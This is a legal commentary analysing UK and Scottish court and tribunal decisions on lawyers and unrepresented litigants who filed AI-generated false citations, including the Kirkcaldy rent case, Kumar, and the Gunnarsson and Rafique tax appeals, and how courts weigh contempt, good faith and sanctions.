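Contempt can bring up to two years in prison. Negligence is not enough, and the court can decide not to pursue a possible contempt, as it did with Forey. The police become involved only in the worst cases. Deliberately placing false material before a court to interfere with justice is the crime of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. In a case that predates chatbots (the disciplinary decision is from 2008), a barrister was jailed for 12 months for getting another person to put a fake authority before a court.

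A court chooses between these sanctions by considering how the false material came before it, how much time and money the other side and the court spent dealing with it, whether it affected the case, and what the lawyer did to limit the damage. The court also considers whether the lawyer gave "an immediate, full and truthful explanation". Admonishment alone is rarely enough, so referral to a regulator is the usual minimum in practice.

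The false citation changed nothing in Ayinde's case, which had ended before the wasted costs hearing because the council had housed him. D'Avola, an editor of law reports, gives a reason to be severe even in such cases. If nobody notices an invented case, a judge may repeat it in a judgment, and the National Archives publishes thousands of judgments a year that no law reporter has checked. A later lawyer could then find the invented case in a genuine judgment. Even a judgment that exposes a fake citation puts it online, where a search tool may collect it along with real ones.

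### Kumar and the Dudley solicitors

The first disciplinary ruling on false AI citations was the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), dated 25 August. Kumar was not an English solicitor, but the SRA's rules applied to him as a registered foreign lawyer. He had pleaded guilty to knowingly employing an immigration client who had no right to work, and the SRA brought a disciplinary case over the conviction.

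Kumar defended himself and filed a written answer on 12 March 2026. The SRA's barrister found that two of its citations were wrong and that two other cases did not support what Kumar said about them. The SRA asked for an explanation and directed him to *Ayinde*. Kumar emailed the next day with an apology, an admission that he had used AI, and supposed corrections. He had also used AI to write this email, which contained new mistakes, including a quoted word that does not appear in the judgment he cited. The SRA added the false citations to the charges.

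Kumar argued that he had thought *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor, was not practising and regarded himself as a member of the public. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal rejected this because the SRA still regulated him. It also held that the duty is the same whether a lawyer sends the material to a court, a tribunal or a regulator, and whether the errors come from AI, a search engine or another person. In July, Ross had said much the same about lay people's submissions.

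The tribunal struck Kumar off the Register of Foreign Lawyers, although the SRA had not alleged dishonesty. It found that he had misled the tribunal and his regulator and had failed to act with integrity. Repeating the misconduct after a clear warning counted most heavily against him, and his medical evidence did not excuse him. The SRA's own barrister had suggested that the fact he was acting for himself was a mitigating feature, but the tribunal disagreed because Kumar stood to benefit directly from his misconduct.

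The tribunal said it would have struck him off for the false citations alone. But Kumar is a poor guide to what would happen to a solicitor with a clean record who made one mistake and corrected it. The tribunal noted that mistakes happen, that misconduct has to be serious, and that other panels can treat different facts differently.

It also distinguished wrong citations from wrong law. All four cases it examined in Kumar's answer exist, although its summary mentions "non-existent cases". It did not treat typographical errors in citations as misconduct. Its own judgment contains such an error, giving the number of *SRA v James* as 3058 in one place and 2058 in another.

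The County Court at Dudley had considered contempt a few months earlier, in a small claim about the return of goods. In *Mrs Sabrena Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, Judge Grimshaw (2026) examined three documents that the firm AML Legal had filed for an appeal. They gave one case the citation of a family law decision and cited two others that had no clear relevance. Some passages read like a chatbot's advice to its user. A note on one case included the words "your client was a litigant in person", and a reference to the evidence ended in an unfilled "[ref]". The opposing barrister had pointed out the problems.

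Mahmood Hussain, a solicitor who qualified in 1995, took responsibility. He said that a paralegal had used research tools, including those in the firm's case management software, and that he had read the summaries without verifying them. One document ended with the name of the firm's director, Kossar Qureshi. Both solicitors said the software had inserted it automatically, an explanation Grimshaw "struggled" to understand.

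Grimshaw did not find contempt or start proceedings. He thought the evidence unlikely to show that the solicitors knew the material was false. They had apologised, the cases seemed to exist, and the firm had instructed a barrister to write a new argument once it learned of the problem. But he considered criticism alone insufficient, so he referred both solicitors to the SRA and had the judgment published. He called the conduct "reckless" at one point and "probably" negligent at another. The difference can matter for contempt, because someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true may lack an honest belief in it.

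The large firm Pinsent Masons and three of its solicitors also face a referral to the SRA over the false insolvency rule in *Cork v Smith*, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026 (Dino, *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors*, 2026). These include concerns about supervision and confidentiality, so 42 is not a count of false citations.

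### The position of Scottish lawyers

Scotland has its own courts and law of procedure, so a decision of the English High Court does not bind Scottish judges. They may follow its reasoning if they find it convincing, as they did with *Barton v Wright Hassall*. Morton Fraser MacRoberts report that the sheriff in the Kirkcaldy rent case expressly endorsed the duty to check AI research as set out in *Ayinde* and extended it to lay litigants.

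The duty to check applies easily in Scotland too, because judges in both systems have to be able to trust what lawyers tell them about the law. Other parts of the ruling are specific to England and Wales. The court's demand for action by leaders of the profession covers legal services "within this jurisdiction". The wasted costs and contempt procedures come from English legislation and court rules, so a Scottish judge would have to use Scottish powers over expenses and contempt.

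The Law Society of Scotland, the professional body for Scottish solicitors, launched its *Guide to Generative AI* in October 2024, before the *Ayinde* ruling. The guide warns of invented case citations and tells solicitors to verify what the software produces, because they remain "ultimately accountable" for their advice. It bases this on existing practice rules. Rule B1.3 requires independent advice, so a solicitor must not simply defer to the software. Rule B1.10 requires competence, so a solicitor must be able to assess the output without the software's help.

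The guide compares using AI for core legal advice to relying on an unqualified member of staff. It also warns that the answer may come from the wrong legal system, which matters more in Scotland than in England. A real English case on service charges, for example, might be of little use to a factor in Glasgow. Asking the chatbot whether its answer applies in Scotland doesn't solve this, since that reply needs checking too.

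Most of the guide concerns advice to clients, confidentiality and data protection, and its list of relevant practice rules includes none about misleading a court. The Law Society of Scotland's later article, *Risk management for law firms in the age of AI*, helps fill that gap by using *Ayinde* as a warning. Solicitors also have an insurance reason to comply, because the insurer behind the profession's shared policy has confirmed that it covers work done with AI, provided the solicitor follows the Law Society's rules.

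Advocates, who specialise in court work much as English barristers do, belong to a separate body, the Faculty of Advocates. The Faculty does not appear to have published guidance on AI, though it may have advised its members privately. Advocates could benefit from such guidance because they write many of the arguments that reach the higher courts.

In July 2026 the law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (MFMac) called Scotland "fortunate" to have no reported cases of legal practitioners misusing AI before its courts. That still appeared to be true in early December 2026. The lack of reported cases does not mean that Scottish lawyers avoid AI or always check its output. A month before the firm's article, Scotland's most senior judge had said that AI-generated submissions were already reaching the Inner House, the appeal division of the Court of Session, according to the Judiciary of Scotland's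 *Lord President's address to the Royal Faculty of Procurators* (2026). Such submissions may be accurate, and party litigants may have written some of them.

Published judgments can also omit a professional's part in a false citation. Lee notes that in some of the UK incidents, an adviser prepared material for someone who was otherwise unrepresented. The document then has the litigant's name on it, and the judge may never learn who did the research.

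## The Kirkcaldy rent case and the line between carelessness and contempt

Six months before Ross's warning to Bakshi, a sheriff in Kirkcaldy had to decide whether two landlords had committed contempt of court by citing legal sources that an AI tool had given them. David and Leslie Meek, partners in the firm Your Home Partners, claimed £5,000 in unpaid rent from two former tenants. Neither side had a lawyer. MacRitchie (2026) recounts the case step by step in *Your Home Partners against Michael William Kellichan and Michelle Hood*, a note dated 19 January.

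### Two rejections and a longer argument

The dispute was about who could hear the claim. Section 71 of the Private Housing (Tenancies) (Scotland) Act 2016 gives the First-tier Tribunal (Housing and Property Chamber), instead of the sheriff, jurisdiction over civil cases "arising from" a private residential tenancy, the kind of let that private landlords in Scotland have used since December 2017. The Meeks argued that their tenancy was over, so the rent had become a simple debt.

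MacRitchie had the sheriff clerk reject the claim form. The Meeks replied by email that it was their "clear understanding" that simple procedure was the correct route for a landlord who only wanted money after a tenancy had ended. MacRitchie had the clerk reject the claim again, this time with an explanation of section 71. The Meeks replied the same day with a much more detailed argument, now citing two tribunal decisions, FTS/HPC/CV/19/3145 and FTS/HPC/CV/20/0624. They said that in both cases the tribunal had refused to deal with a tenancy that had ended and had sent the landlord to the sheriff court. Their papers also cited a section of the Small Claims (Scotland) Rules and a section of an Interest on Debts (Scotland) Act 1985.

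MacRitchie could not find the two decisions, which would not have bound him anyway. But in case they were real and unreported, he fixed a hearing on the point so that the Meeks could argue from them. He later wrote that he found the law so clear that he "would not have assigned a discussion" if the Meeks had not claimed to have these cases.

The Meeks therefore got a hearing because of the references, after their argument had twice failed to get them one. In the NatWest appeal, Jennings's missing cases had only obscured the real issues. MacRitchie gave up court time to be fair to people without a lawyer, so a considerate judge is easier to mislead in this way than an impatient one.

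### From the order for copies to the admission

Before the hearing, MacRitchie ordered the Meeks to lodge copies of the two decisions, the rule and the statute. He also sent them links to two real cases and told them to read both. One was *Anderson v Stark*, which Ross had decided in 2019 as a member of the Upper Tribunal. Ross held that a claim against a tenant's guarantor arose from the tenancy, even though the guarantee was a separate agreement. A claim for the rent itself arises from the tenancy much more clearly.

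Meanwhile the tribunal told the sheriff clerk that it had no cases with those references.

The Meeks first lodged much the same argument again. Then they lodged purported extracts from the rule and the statute. Neither the rule nor the statute exists, so the quoted text was invented too, although other legislation deals with the same subjects. Finally, they lodged a "Statement in Support of Jurisdiction" "in place of the Tribunal cases", which repeated their argument without the two references.

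At the hearing, the Meeks said they too had contacted the tribunal, that it did not know of the decisions, and that they no longer relied on them. They admitted the case references, legislation and extracts had come from online AI. They said they had used it in good faith and had not known that any of the material was false.

The invented extracts illustrate how an attempt to check can fail. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks things up will naturally go back to it when a judge asks for a copy of a statute, and it can produce the text as easily as it produced the title. MacRitchie does not say this is how the Meeks got the extracts, but it would fit what they told him.

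People had also given the Meeks unhelpful information. Sheriff officers, who serve court papers and enforce court orders, had told them that the sheriff court could hear the claim. By their account, the tribunal had said it did not know whether it could. MacRitchie suspected that a clerk had not wanted to commit the tribunal before anyone applied.

The Meeks' best support came from a genuine document, the Scottish Government's explanatory notes to the 2016 legislation, which gave rent arrears as an example of a dispute that might arise "during the course of a tenancy". MacRitchie accepted that this looked helpful to them at first sight. He rejected the point because the arrears had built up while the tenancy was running, whatever happened to it later, and the Meeks would have had no contractual claim to the money without the tenancy. He dismissed the case. The Meeks had preferred the sheriff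 court because they thought it would be quicker, but they would now have to start again in the tribunal to pursue the rent.

### How MacRitchie reasoned about contempt

Even in a small claim, a sheriff can punish contempt with up to three months in prison. Scottish Legal News' *Mother jailed for contempt of court over failure to allow contact* describes a sheriff who imposed the full three months on a mother, who later won her appeal.

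MacRitchie wrote that lodging false legal references "has the potential to obstruct justice", and in this case it had already caused an unnecessary hearing. He then quoted the passage in *Ayinde* on the professional duty to check AI research, and saw "no reason why that duty should not also apply to lay persons". He thought that without such a duty, false references could significantly obstruct the way courts manage their cases.

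MacRitchie was satisfied that the Meeks had not knowingly tried to waste the court's time or mislead it, but he found "a degree of recklessness" in their delay in checking the references, which they did only after lodging them. He did not criticise them for using AI or for getting the law wrong.

"Recklessness" may be too strong here. Lawyers usually use it for someone who sees a risk and takes it anyway, and MacRitchie did not find that the Meeks knew AI tools invent cases. If they did not know, "careless" describes them better. The difference matters because MacRitchie placed them so close to contempt. He saw "a fine line" between contempt and something less when a lay person fails to make reasonable checks.

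MacRitchie concluded that the Meeks' conduct did not reach the threshold for contempt, because they had acted in good faith and had "essentially withdrawn" the references before the hearing. He therefore did not need to start proceedings. Sarah Forey's case in *Ayinde*, by contrast, had met the English threshold.

Withdrawal is the weaker of MacRitchie's two reasons. The word "essentially" obscures the fact that the withdrawal may have been incomplete. The Meeks' final statement dropped the tribunal cases, but MacRitchie does not record that they ever withdrew the rule or the statute. Withdrawing a reference also does not change what a person believed when they lodged it. It is still decent evidence of honesty, since someone who meant to deceive the court would have had little reason to ring the tribunal and then abandon the cases.

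The Meeks were more candid than Emmanuel Diamond had been with the High Court in England a few weeks earlier, in *Wemimo Mercy Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Limited* (Constable, 2025). Diamond ran the litigation for a woman without a lawyer. When the court asked for a copy of a case cited on her behalf, he replied that he had made "diligent efforts" to find it and had stepped back from the litigation when the document citing it was filed. Mr Justice Constable rejected this as "wholly untrue". The case did not exist, and an earlier document with Diamond's signature cited another non-existent case.

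### Good faith in the Scottish law of contempt

MacRitchie ended his note by warning that a party could be in contempt in such circumstances "even if done in good faith". MFMac's *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) likewise concludes that good faith "is not a complete answer", and that later litigants may not get the same latitude. MacRitchie's warning goes further than *Ayinde*, under which an honest belief in the material rules out contempt. It implies that a landlord in Fife who honestly trusted a chatbot could be more exposed to contempt than an English barrister who did the same.

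Scots law probably does not go that far. The only authority MacRitchie cited on contempt was *Ayinde*, but the Scottish courts have much case law of their own on the subject. A five-judge court considered contempt in *Robertson and Gough*. The High Court of Justiciary followed that decision in *Remit Of A Trial Judge Of An Issue Of Possible Contempt*, holding that contempt means "wilful defiance of, or disrespect towards, the court", or a wilful challenge to its authority.

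A 2015 Inner House ruling is the most helpful to an honest litigant. Two social workers had stopped a mother's court-ordered weekly contact with her children in care because they believed it was causing the children serious distress (McRae, 2015, *Contempt, or good faith?*). After five days of evidence, the sheriff found both in contempt, but the Inner House quashed the findings. It held that a decision taken out of genuine concern was not contempt, even if the concern was unfounded and the social workers' practice had been poor. Accidental conduct was not contempt either. Someone who unknowingly cites a false case would seem to have a stronger claim to good faith than social workers who knowingly departed from a court order.

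But six weeks before the Kirkcaldy note, the Sheriff Appeal Court had taken an approach that sounds much stricter. In *Secretary of State for Business and Trade against Garry Pettigrew* (Ross, 2025), the court upheld a contempt finding against a man who had photographed two people in a witness room. The pictures then appeared on social media with insulting comments, which he reposted. He said he had not known the two were witnesses in his case. Ross, who gave the court's opinion, held that his knowledge and intentions were irrelevant. Contempt requires only "intent to do the actions complained of", and the court judges objectively whether those actions challenge its authority.

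How this applies to a false citation depends on what counts as the action. If the action is lodging submissions, the Meeks had the necessary intent, but so does nearly everyone who files an invented case, however innocently. If the action is lodging a *false* reference, the Meeks did not intend it, because they thought the references were real. The second reading seems better, because a person who trusts an invented citation can't see what makes it harmful. Pettigrew, by contrast, took his photographs in a building with a notice forbidding them, and he could see everything that made his conduct offensive as he did it.

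MacRitchie's warning still has some merit. The judges in *Robertson and Gough* counted a spectator's mobile phone ringing in court as a minor contempt, and that usually happens because someone forgot to switch the phone off. So Scottish judges have not reserved the word only for deliberate defiance. A sheriff could perhaps treat a careless citation the same way, particularly after a clear notice about checking AI output. Without a notice or an earlier warning, a finding of contempt against someone who honestly believed the citation was real looks vulnerable on appeal.

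A contempt case would also need a more careful procedure. In a 2018 Court of Session case, counsel argued from earlier rulings that contempt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt and that nobody can force the accused person to give evidence. In the social workers' case, the Inner House doubted that it was lawful to make them present their evidence first, because this in effect left them to prove their innocence. The Meeks, two landlords without a lawyer, told MacRitchie about the AI at a hearing on jurisdiction, and he mentions no warning beforehand that their answers might count against them. The two solicitors in the Dudley case had less need of a warning, but Grimshaw told them in advance that contempt might arise, that they should consider taking legal advice and that they had a right not to incriminate themselves.

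### A lawyer's duty for people who are not lawyers

MacRitchie extended the duty from lawyers to lay people in one sentence, and the passage he quoted does not directly support this. It describes a "professional duty" that applies to people "in the course of their professional work". Sharp relied on senior lawyers and regulators to see that lawyers comply, and neither group oversaw the Meeks.

His reason for the extension is that an invented case wastes the same amount of court time whether a solicitor or a landlord files it, which is hard to dispute. Constable called false citations "just as unsatisfactory" when they come from someone without a lawyer. Matheson's *Judicial guidance on AI use in litigation* reports that the Irish Court of Appeal has said every litigant must check what an AI tool produces, partly so that opponents do not go on "a wild goose chase". Jackson Russell's *Artificial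 intelligence legal assistance* reports that the Supreme Court of New Zealand has said much the same, and added that in serious cases even a lay person's false citations could amount to contempt.

Still, equal harm does not show that landlords and solicitors should have the same duty to check. A solicitor has learned what a law report is, where to find one and how to tell whether a later court has overruled a case. It is fair to expect a landlord to look for a case and try to read it, but probably not to check whether it has been overruled. MacRitchie may have meant this when he described the fault as "not reasonably checking", since what is reasonable can depend on who is checking.

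Enforcement is the bigger difficulty, because a court cannot refer a lay person to a regulator, the usual step against a lawyer in England. It can criticise lay people or order them to pay expenses, but an expenses order does little when their opponents have no lawyer to pay, as in Kirkcaldy. If the duty is the same for everyone, courts may consider contempt sooner for lay people than for lawyers because they have fewer alternatives. Constable partly allowed for this by saying that the sanction for a lay person might differ.

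Expenses can work well as a sanction where real money is at stake. In *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S* (Kerr, 2025), an unrepresented couple in England had in substance won their appeal against enforcement of a Danish debt, but had cited a case that did not exist. Mr Justice Kerr assumed that they had not known this, and "narrowly" decided against summoning them for contempt. He refused them their costs of the appeal, partly because even an innocent attempt to mislead "strikes at the heart of the judicial process" and partly because their documents were long and repetitive. The couple lost costs to which they would otherwise have had a good claim, and nobody had to decide whether they were guilty of contempt.

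A lay duty in Scotland could also rest on the simple procedure rules instead of *Ayinde*. The rules, published by the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service, list the parties' own responsibilities, one of which is to follow the sheriff's orders. Once MacRitchie had ordered copies, the Meeks had to produce the documents or admit that they couldn't, and this obligation didn't depend on membership of a profession. A sheriff who relied on that rule would not need to work out how much of a solicitor's duty a landlord has. The rule would have been a firmer basis for criticising the invented extracts in particular, because the Meeks lodged them after the order.

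### The tribunal decision that turned out to exist

The tribunal's answer to the sheriff clerk was wrong. Mitchell Skilling, whose doctoral thesis dealt with the words "arising from a tenancy", searched for both decisions and published the result in the Law Society of Scotland's *Journal* in May 2026. The first decision is real, and Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff rejects AI-derived submissions in rent arrears claim by party litigant* also notes that it is on the tribunal's website.

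The decision does not help the Meeks. A landlord had applied to recover a property let under an older type of tenancy. The landlord's solicitor left information out of the form and did not answer the tribunal's request for it, so on 25 November 2019 the tribunal rejected the application. The decision is one of hundreds in nearly identical terms, and nothing in it suggests the tribunal lacked the power to deal with the case.

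Skilling could not find the second decision. It may be unpublished or invented, or it may be in the database but missed in the search. The Meeks' references therefore had different problems.

| Reference | What it turned out to be |
|---|---|
| FTS/HPC/CV/19/3145 | A real decision on a different question |
| FTS/HPC/CV/20/0624 | Not found, but possibly real |
| Small Claims (Scotland) Rules, section 41A | Invented, with invented text |
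| Interest on Debts (Scotland) Act 1985, section 1 | Invented, with invented text |
| Tribunal procedure rules, Rule 111 | A real rule, without the requirement the Meeks attributed to it |

The AI tool may have taken the first reference from a real web page and attached a false holding to it, or it may have made up a number that happened to match a real case. Judging by the references listed in the Housing and Property Chamber's *Other Private Tenancy Applications Decisions*, the tribunal appears to number its applications in one series each year. In 2019 the series ran past 3,000, so a made-up number in that range has a fair chance of matching a real application.

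Finding the decision is hard because the tribunal's search page has no field for reference numbers. Users can filter only by the parties' names, which the Meeks did not have, or by the procedural rule under which someone applied. Skilling counted more than 1,500 pages of eviction and civil decisions. Filtering for Rule 111, which covers civil claims about private residential tenancies, still left 441 pages, and users cannot jump to a particular page.

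Even that filter might miss the right case. Skilling treats "CV" as marking a Rule 111 application, but the Housing and Property Chamber's decision *FTS/HPC/CV/19/3189*, which has a reference close to the Meeks' first one, is listed under Rule 70. The decision the Meeks cited also concerned an older kind of tenancy, so it may well not appear under Rule 111.

Skilling concludes that the Meeks could not have verified the tribunal cases even if they had wanted to, and considers the state of the database a more serious problem than their use of AI. The criticism of the database is fair, because a sheriff, a sheriff clerk and the tribunal itself all failed to find a decision that the tribunal had published. According to Mondaq's *The Curious Case of Fake Cases*, a court in Qatar that held a lawyer in contempt over fake cases stressed that its own case law was free and easy to search online, which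 a Scottish judge could not say about these tribunal decisions.

The conclusion about the Meeks is less convincing. It does not apply to the statute and the rule, which they could have looked for on the government's free legislation website. And although they could not easily prove that the tribunal decisions were fake, they knew they had never read them. Each published decision has its own page titled with its reference, so an ordinary web search might have found the first one. They would then have seen within minutes that it was about missing paperwork.

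A duty to verify works better in such cases if it requires parties to have read what they cite. A duty only to confirm that a case exists would have failed in Kirkcaldy in two ways. Someone who asked the tribunal would have dropped a real decision as fake, and someone who found the reference online might have felt safe citing a decision that doesn't say what it was cited for. A party who can't find a decision can leave it out or tell the sheriff that they haven't seen it. MacRitchie's order to lodge copies tested whether the cited decisions had been read, and it exposed the problem before anyone knew which references were real.

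The mistake would have mattered more if MacRitchie had gone on to contempt proceedings. A charge that the Meeks had cited two non-existent decisions would have relied on the tribunal's reply to the clerk, and the Meeks could have rebutted half of the charge with a page from the tribunal's website.

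## The Gunnarsson tax appeal and the treatment of unrepresented people

MacRitchie gave the Meeks credit for good faith, and tax judges had already made similar allowances for people without lawyers. In July 2025, a year before Ross warned Bakshi, two Upper Tribunal judges ruled on an appeal by HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, against a web developer who had cited three invented cases. Their decision, *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025), ends with a postscript on how people who represent themselves should use AI. Disputes with HMRC start in the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) and can go on to the Upper Tribunal. Both tribunals cover the whole UK, so the postscript also matters to someone in Scotland who challenges an income tax bill.

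### Three invented cases about pandemic support

During the pandemic, the government made support payments to self-employed people whose trade had suffered. Marc Gunnarsson claimed in May and September 2020 and received £12,918 in all. But he had stopped being self-employed in September 2018 and was doing the same kind of work through his own company. HMRC demanded the money back.

The First-tier Tribunal let Gunnarsson keep the first payment, £6,890, because he honestly believed he qualified. Only five days before he claimed it, HMRC had added a line to its guidance telling limited companies not to apply. HMRC appealed, arguing that honest belief was not part of the legal test.

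Gunnarsson had to file a skeleton argument, a written outline of his case, seven days before the hearing. When he didn't, the tribunal emailed him a plain-language explanation of what one might include. He filed a draft on 20 May 2025, the day before the hearing. It cited three First-tier Tribunal decisions, *Patel v HMRC*, *Ali v HMRC* and *Kamran v HMRC*, each with a correctly formatted neutral citation.

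None of the cases exists, and each supposedly decided a point that Gunnarsson was arguing. In *Patel*, the tribunal was said to have found HMRC's guidance unclear and taken account of the claimant's reasonable belief. *Ali* was supposedly about relying on an accountant, and *Kamran* about someone who carried on with the same work. The judges discussed a real decision, *Joshua Taylor v HMRC*, which went against a fitness coach who, like Gunnarsson, had moved his trade into a company. If Gunnarsson had researched the law honestly, he would have learned that he was likely to lose.

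HMRC searched public and internal databases, could not find the three cases and challenged Gunnarsson. Later the same day he filed a new version of his submissions without them, and at the hearing he accepted that he had used AI software to help write his submissions.

The judges, Rupert Jones and Vimal Tilakapala, allowed HMRC's appeal. A company is a separate legal person, so the trade belonged to the company and Gunnarsson's belief about his own status was irrelevant. He has to repay both sums, with interest but no penalty. The invented cases did not affect the result, and even real First-tier decisions would not have bound the Upper Tribunal.

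### Responsible but not "highly culpable"

Scottish Financial News' *Judge scolds taxpayer who used AI to fight HMRC* attributes the postscript to Jones, although both judges gave the decision. They wrote that unrepresented parties, "just as legal representatives, remain responsible for the accuracy" of the evidence and legal arguments they present.

They also quoted guidance for judges, updated in April 2025, that is more sympathetic in tone. According to the guidance, a chatbot may be the only advice some litigants get, and they rarely have the skills to check its legal information independently. A judge who suspects a litigant has used one should ask about it and what checks the litigant made, and explain that litigants are responsible for what they file.

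Jones and Tilakapala distinguished responsibility from blame, which made it seem less harsh to hold people responsible for accuracy they can rarely check. Gunnarsson was responsible for the three cases, but they did not consider him "highly culpable" because he had no legal training and did not owe the same duties as a regulated lawyer. He was also short of time because of other commitments, and was doing his best to help the tribunal.

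They added that he may not have understood that the material was fictitious rather than just unreliable. This is their most persuasive reason. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes might expect one to misread a case, but not to invent a case's name, number and outcome. Time pressure is a weaker excuse, since Gunnarsson had already missed the deadline and his late filing left HMRC less than a day to check it.

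The Upper Tribunal warned that "in the appropriate case" it may take such matters very seriously, and that many of the sanctions listed in *Ayinde* are available to it. The judges did not define an appropriate case, but they mentioned that an opponent or tribunal may miss the errors, or that a tribunal may have to postpone a hearing to investigate them. If those effects count, a person as innocent as Gunnarsson could face a heavier sanction because the opponent was less thorough than HMRC.

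### Rafique's seven emails

Omar Rafique used AI for much longer. He had been a director of Karma Lounge in Worthing, and City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* describes him as a restaurateur. In April 2024 HMRC sent him letters about penalties transferred to him from the company, demanding £51,203 and warning that he could face bankruptcy. He appealed two days later but never supplied the decisions he wanted to challenge.

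In *Omar Rafique v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), Judge Bailey of the First-tier Tribunal found that AI had generated seven emails Rafique sent between February and November 2025. Several still contained blanks for the user to fill in. One asked for more time and gave the cause of the delay as "[insert brief explanation if needed]".

Many of the cases in these emails have the names of real cases, although Bailey called them hallucinations. Some had the wrong citation, and most did not support what Rafique claimed. Of the four cases in a skeleton argument from September 2025, one appeared not to exist and the other three were about something else or decided something different. Searching for case names would therefore have exposed fewer of Rafique's errors than of Gunnarsson's.

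In May 2025, Judge Perez reviewed the file and found that Rafique's references led to irrelevant cases. She ordered him to supply 18 items, including correct names and citations for any case he relied on, and warned that the tribunal could strike out his appeal. Three days before the deadline he sent two more emails with false citations and none of the documents.

Rafique gave no explanation for the citations. He blamed the missed deadlines on ill health. He had spent three nights in hospital after a heart attack on 16 July 2025, but Perez's deadline had passed five days before the heart attack. Another judge, Blackwell, gave him two more months. He still sent no copies of the decisions, and the appeal ended automatically in September. In May 2026, Bailey refused to revive it because documents were missing and it lacked proper grounds, and did not rely on the false citations.

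Bailey also decided not to refer Rafique for contempt, because there was no evidence he knew that AI invents cases or that he should check them. The judge understood why an unrepresented person might see AI as a way to "create a more level playing field", but held that every party has a duty not to mislead the tribunal. Bailey then listed what Rafique now knew about AI and false citations. According to Ross Martin's *AI hallucinates at the FTT again*, Rafique could not plead ignorance if he cited false cases again in a further appeal.

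One item on Bailey's list is too broad. Bailey told Rafique that citing fabricated authorities as if they were genuine is contempt, without mentioning what the person citing them knew. Under *Ayinde*, a person who honestly believes the material is genuine is not in contempt, and Bailey's decision not to refer Rafique depended on Rafique's ignorance.

Rafique's treatment looks generous compared with Kumar's, who lost his registration as a foreign lawyer partly for repeating his errors after a warning. But the SRA had directed Kumar to *Ayinde*. By Bailey's account of her order, Perez told Rafique that his references were wrong, which he could have taken to mean typing errors. Blackwell noted in July that Rafique was using AI, and Bailey wrote in October that the skeleton argument appeared to be AI-generated. Neither is recorded as telling him then that AI invents cases. The guidance for judges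 was already in force, and the questions it recommends might have stopped him much sooner.

### A Scottish tax case

Revenue Scotland administers the taxes that the Scottish Parliament controls, such as the one on property purchases, and the Tax Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal for Scotland hears disputes about them. Lee lists only one case from that chamber so far, *LMT Property Investors Ltd v Revenue Scotland*. The entry alone is not enough to establish whether the company used AI, or whether the Scottish tribunal is stricter or more lenient than the tribunals that dealt with Gunnarsson and Rafique.

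### Reasons for leniency

A penalty is hard to justify when the person did not know they were doing anything wrong. One of the first British examples was *Harber v HMRC* in 2023. According to the Law Gazette, Judge Anne Redston accepted that Harber did not know her cases were fabricated or how to find or check case law. When asked whether AI had produced them, Harber said it was possible but she could not see that it made any difference. She may simply not have understood why a judge needs the cases to be real, although her answer sounds defiant.

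Even a careful person may struggle to spot the errors. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025) points out that people unfamiliar with tax find it hard to see the flaws in a persuasively written AI argument, and that the rules change constantly. Bailey found that later cases had overtaken some of Rafique's. Lawyers pay for databases that show which judgments are out of date, but the free websites that publish judgments do not show this reliably. Some free sources are also hard to search, as Skilling (2026), in *Jurisdiction of the First-tier Tribunal, AI submissions, and case discoverability*, found with the Scottish housing tribunal's decisions.

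People also turn to chatbots because they cannot afford a lawyer. If the penalties are severe, a cautious taxpayer may give up a good appeal, while HMRC can still send a barrister. A taxpayer who uses AI can still win an appeal. In January 2026 the First-tier Tribunal allowed an appeal over a child benefit tax charge in *Huish v HMRC*, a case that Tax Journal highlighted for the taxpayer's use of AI.

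Tribunals can be lenient even when professionals are at fault. CMS's *First-Tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) Appeal* (2026) describes *Elden v HMRC*, in which the tribunal called the use of AI "professionally incompetent" but refused HMRC's request to strike out the appeal. It would be odd to strike out the appeal of someone with no adviser for the same mistake.

### Reasons for firmness

Citing invented cases wastes other people's time even when the mistake is innocent. *AI at the tax tribunal*, from ICAS, the professional body for Scottish chartered accountants, quotes the tribunal in *Harber*, which held that invented judgments "waste time and public money" and leave fewer resources for people waiting for their own appeals. Many of those people have no lawyer either. The judges in *Gunnarsson* made the same point, remarking that HMRC had been "put to the trouble" of investigating and that it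 was fortunate it had done so.

Leniency towards one unrepresented person can be unfair to another. HMRC has lawyers and internal databases, but other opponents, like the tenants in Kirkcaldy, may have neither. Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal Property Chamber and Upper Tribunal* (2026) notes that, in the English property cases it reviewed, the false material seemed to come largely from landlords rather than from the leaseholders who had brought the claims. A leaseholder who receives a letter full of invented cases might abandon a good claim before any judge sees it.

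Leniency also weakens the incentive to check citations. The invented cases might have helped Gunnarsson if HMRC had not searched for them, and when HMRC did search, he only had to delete them. Someone who half suspects that a citation is false can save time by filing it anyway. If ignorance is a complete excuse, it is also safer not to ask whether chatbots invent cases. A warning about next time means little to someone who will probably bring only one appeal. These incentives matter more because people without lawyers account for most of the incidents Lee has collected.

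Letting people rely on a chatbot does not always help them. In *Zzaman v HMRC* (2025), a father appealing against the child benefit charge confirmed that AI had helped him prepare his written case. Some of his grounds were unclear and he could not expand on them at the hearing. According to ICAS, the tribunal attributed this to the AI. He lost the appeal, and Scottish Financial News quotes the judge's conclusion that the case "highlights the dangers of reliance on AI tools without human checks". A firm rule might push people like him to write a shorter argument that they understand.

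Penalties only deter people who have heard of them, which weakens the argument from deterrence. Few first-time litigants read tribunal decisions, so punishing Rafique would have done little to stop the next person from trusting a chatbot. Nearly Legal says it is unsurprising that lay people misunderstand AI's limits, but observes that the property tribunal's responses are quickly becoming more severe. If penalties rise faster than public awareness, tribunals will mostly punish people who did not know the risk.

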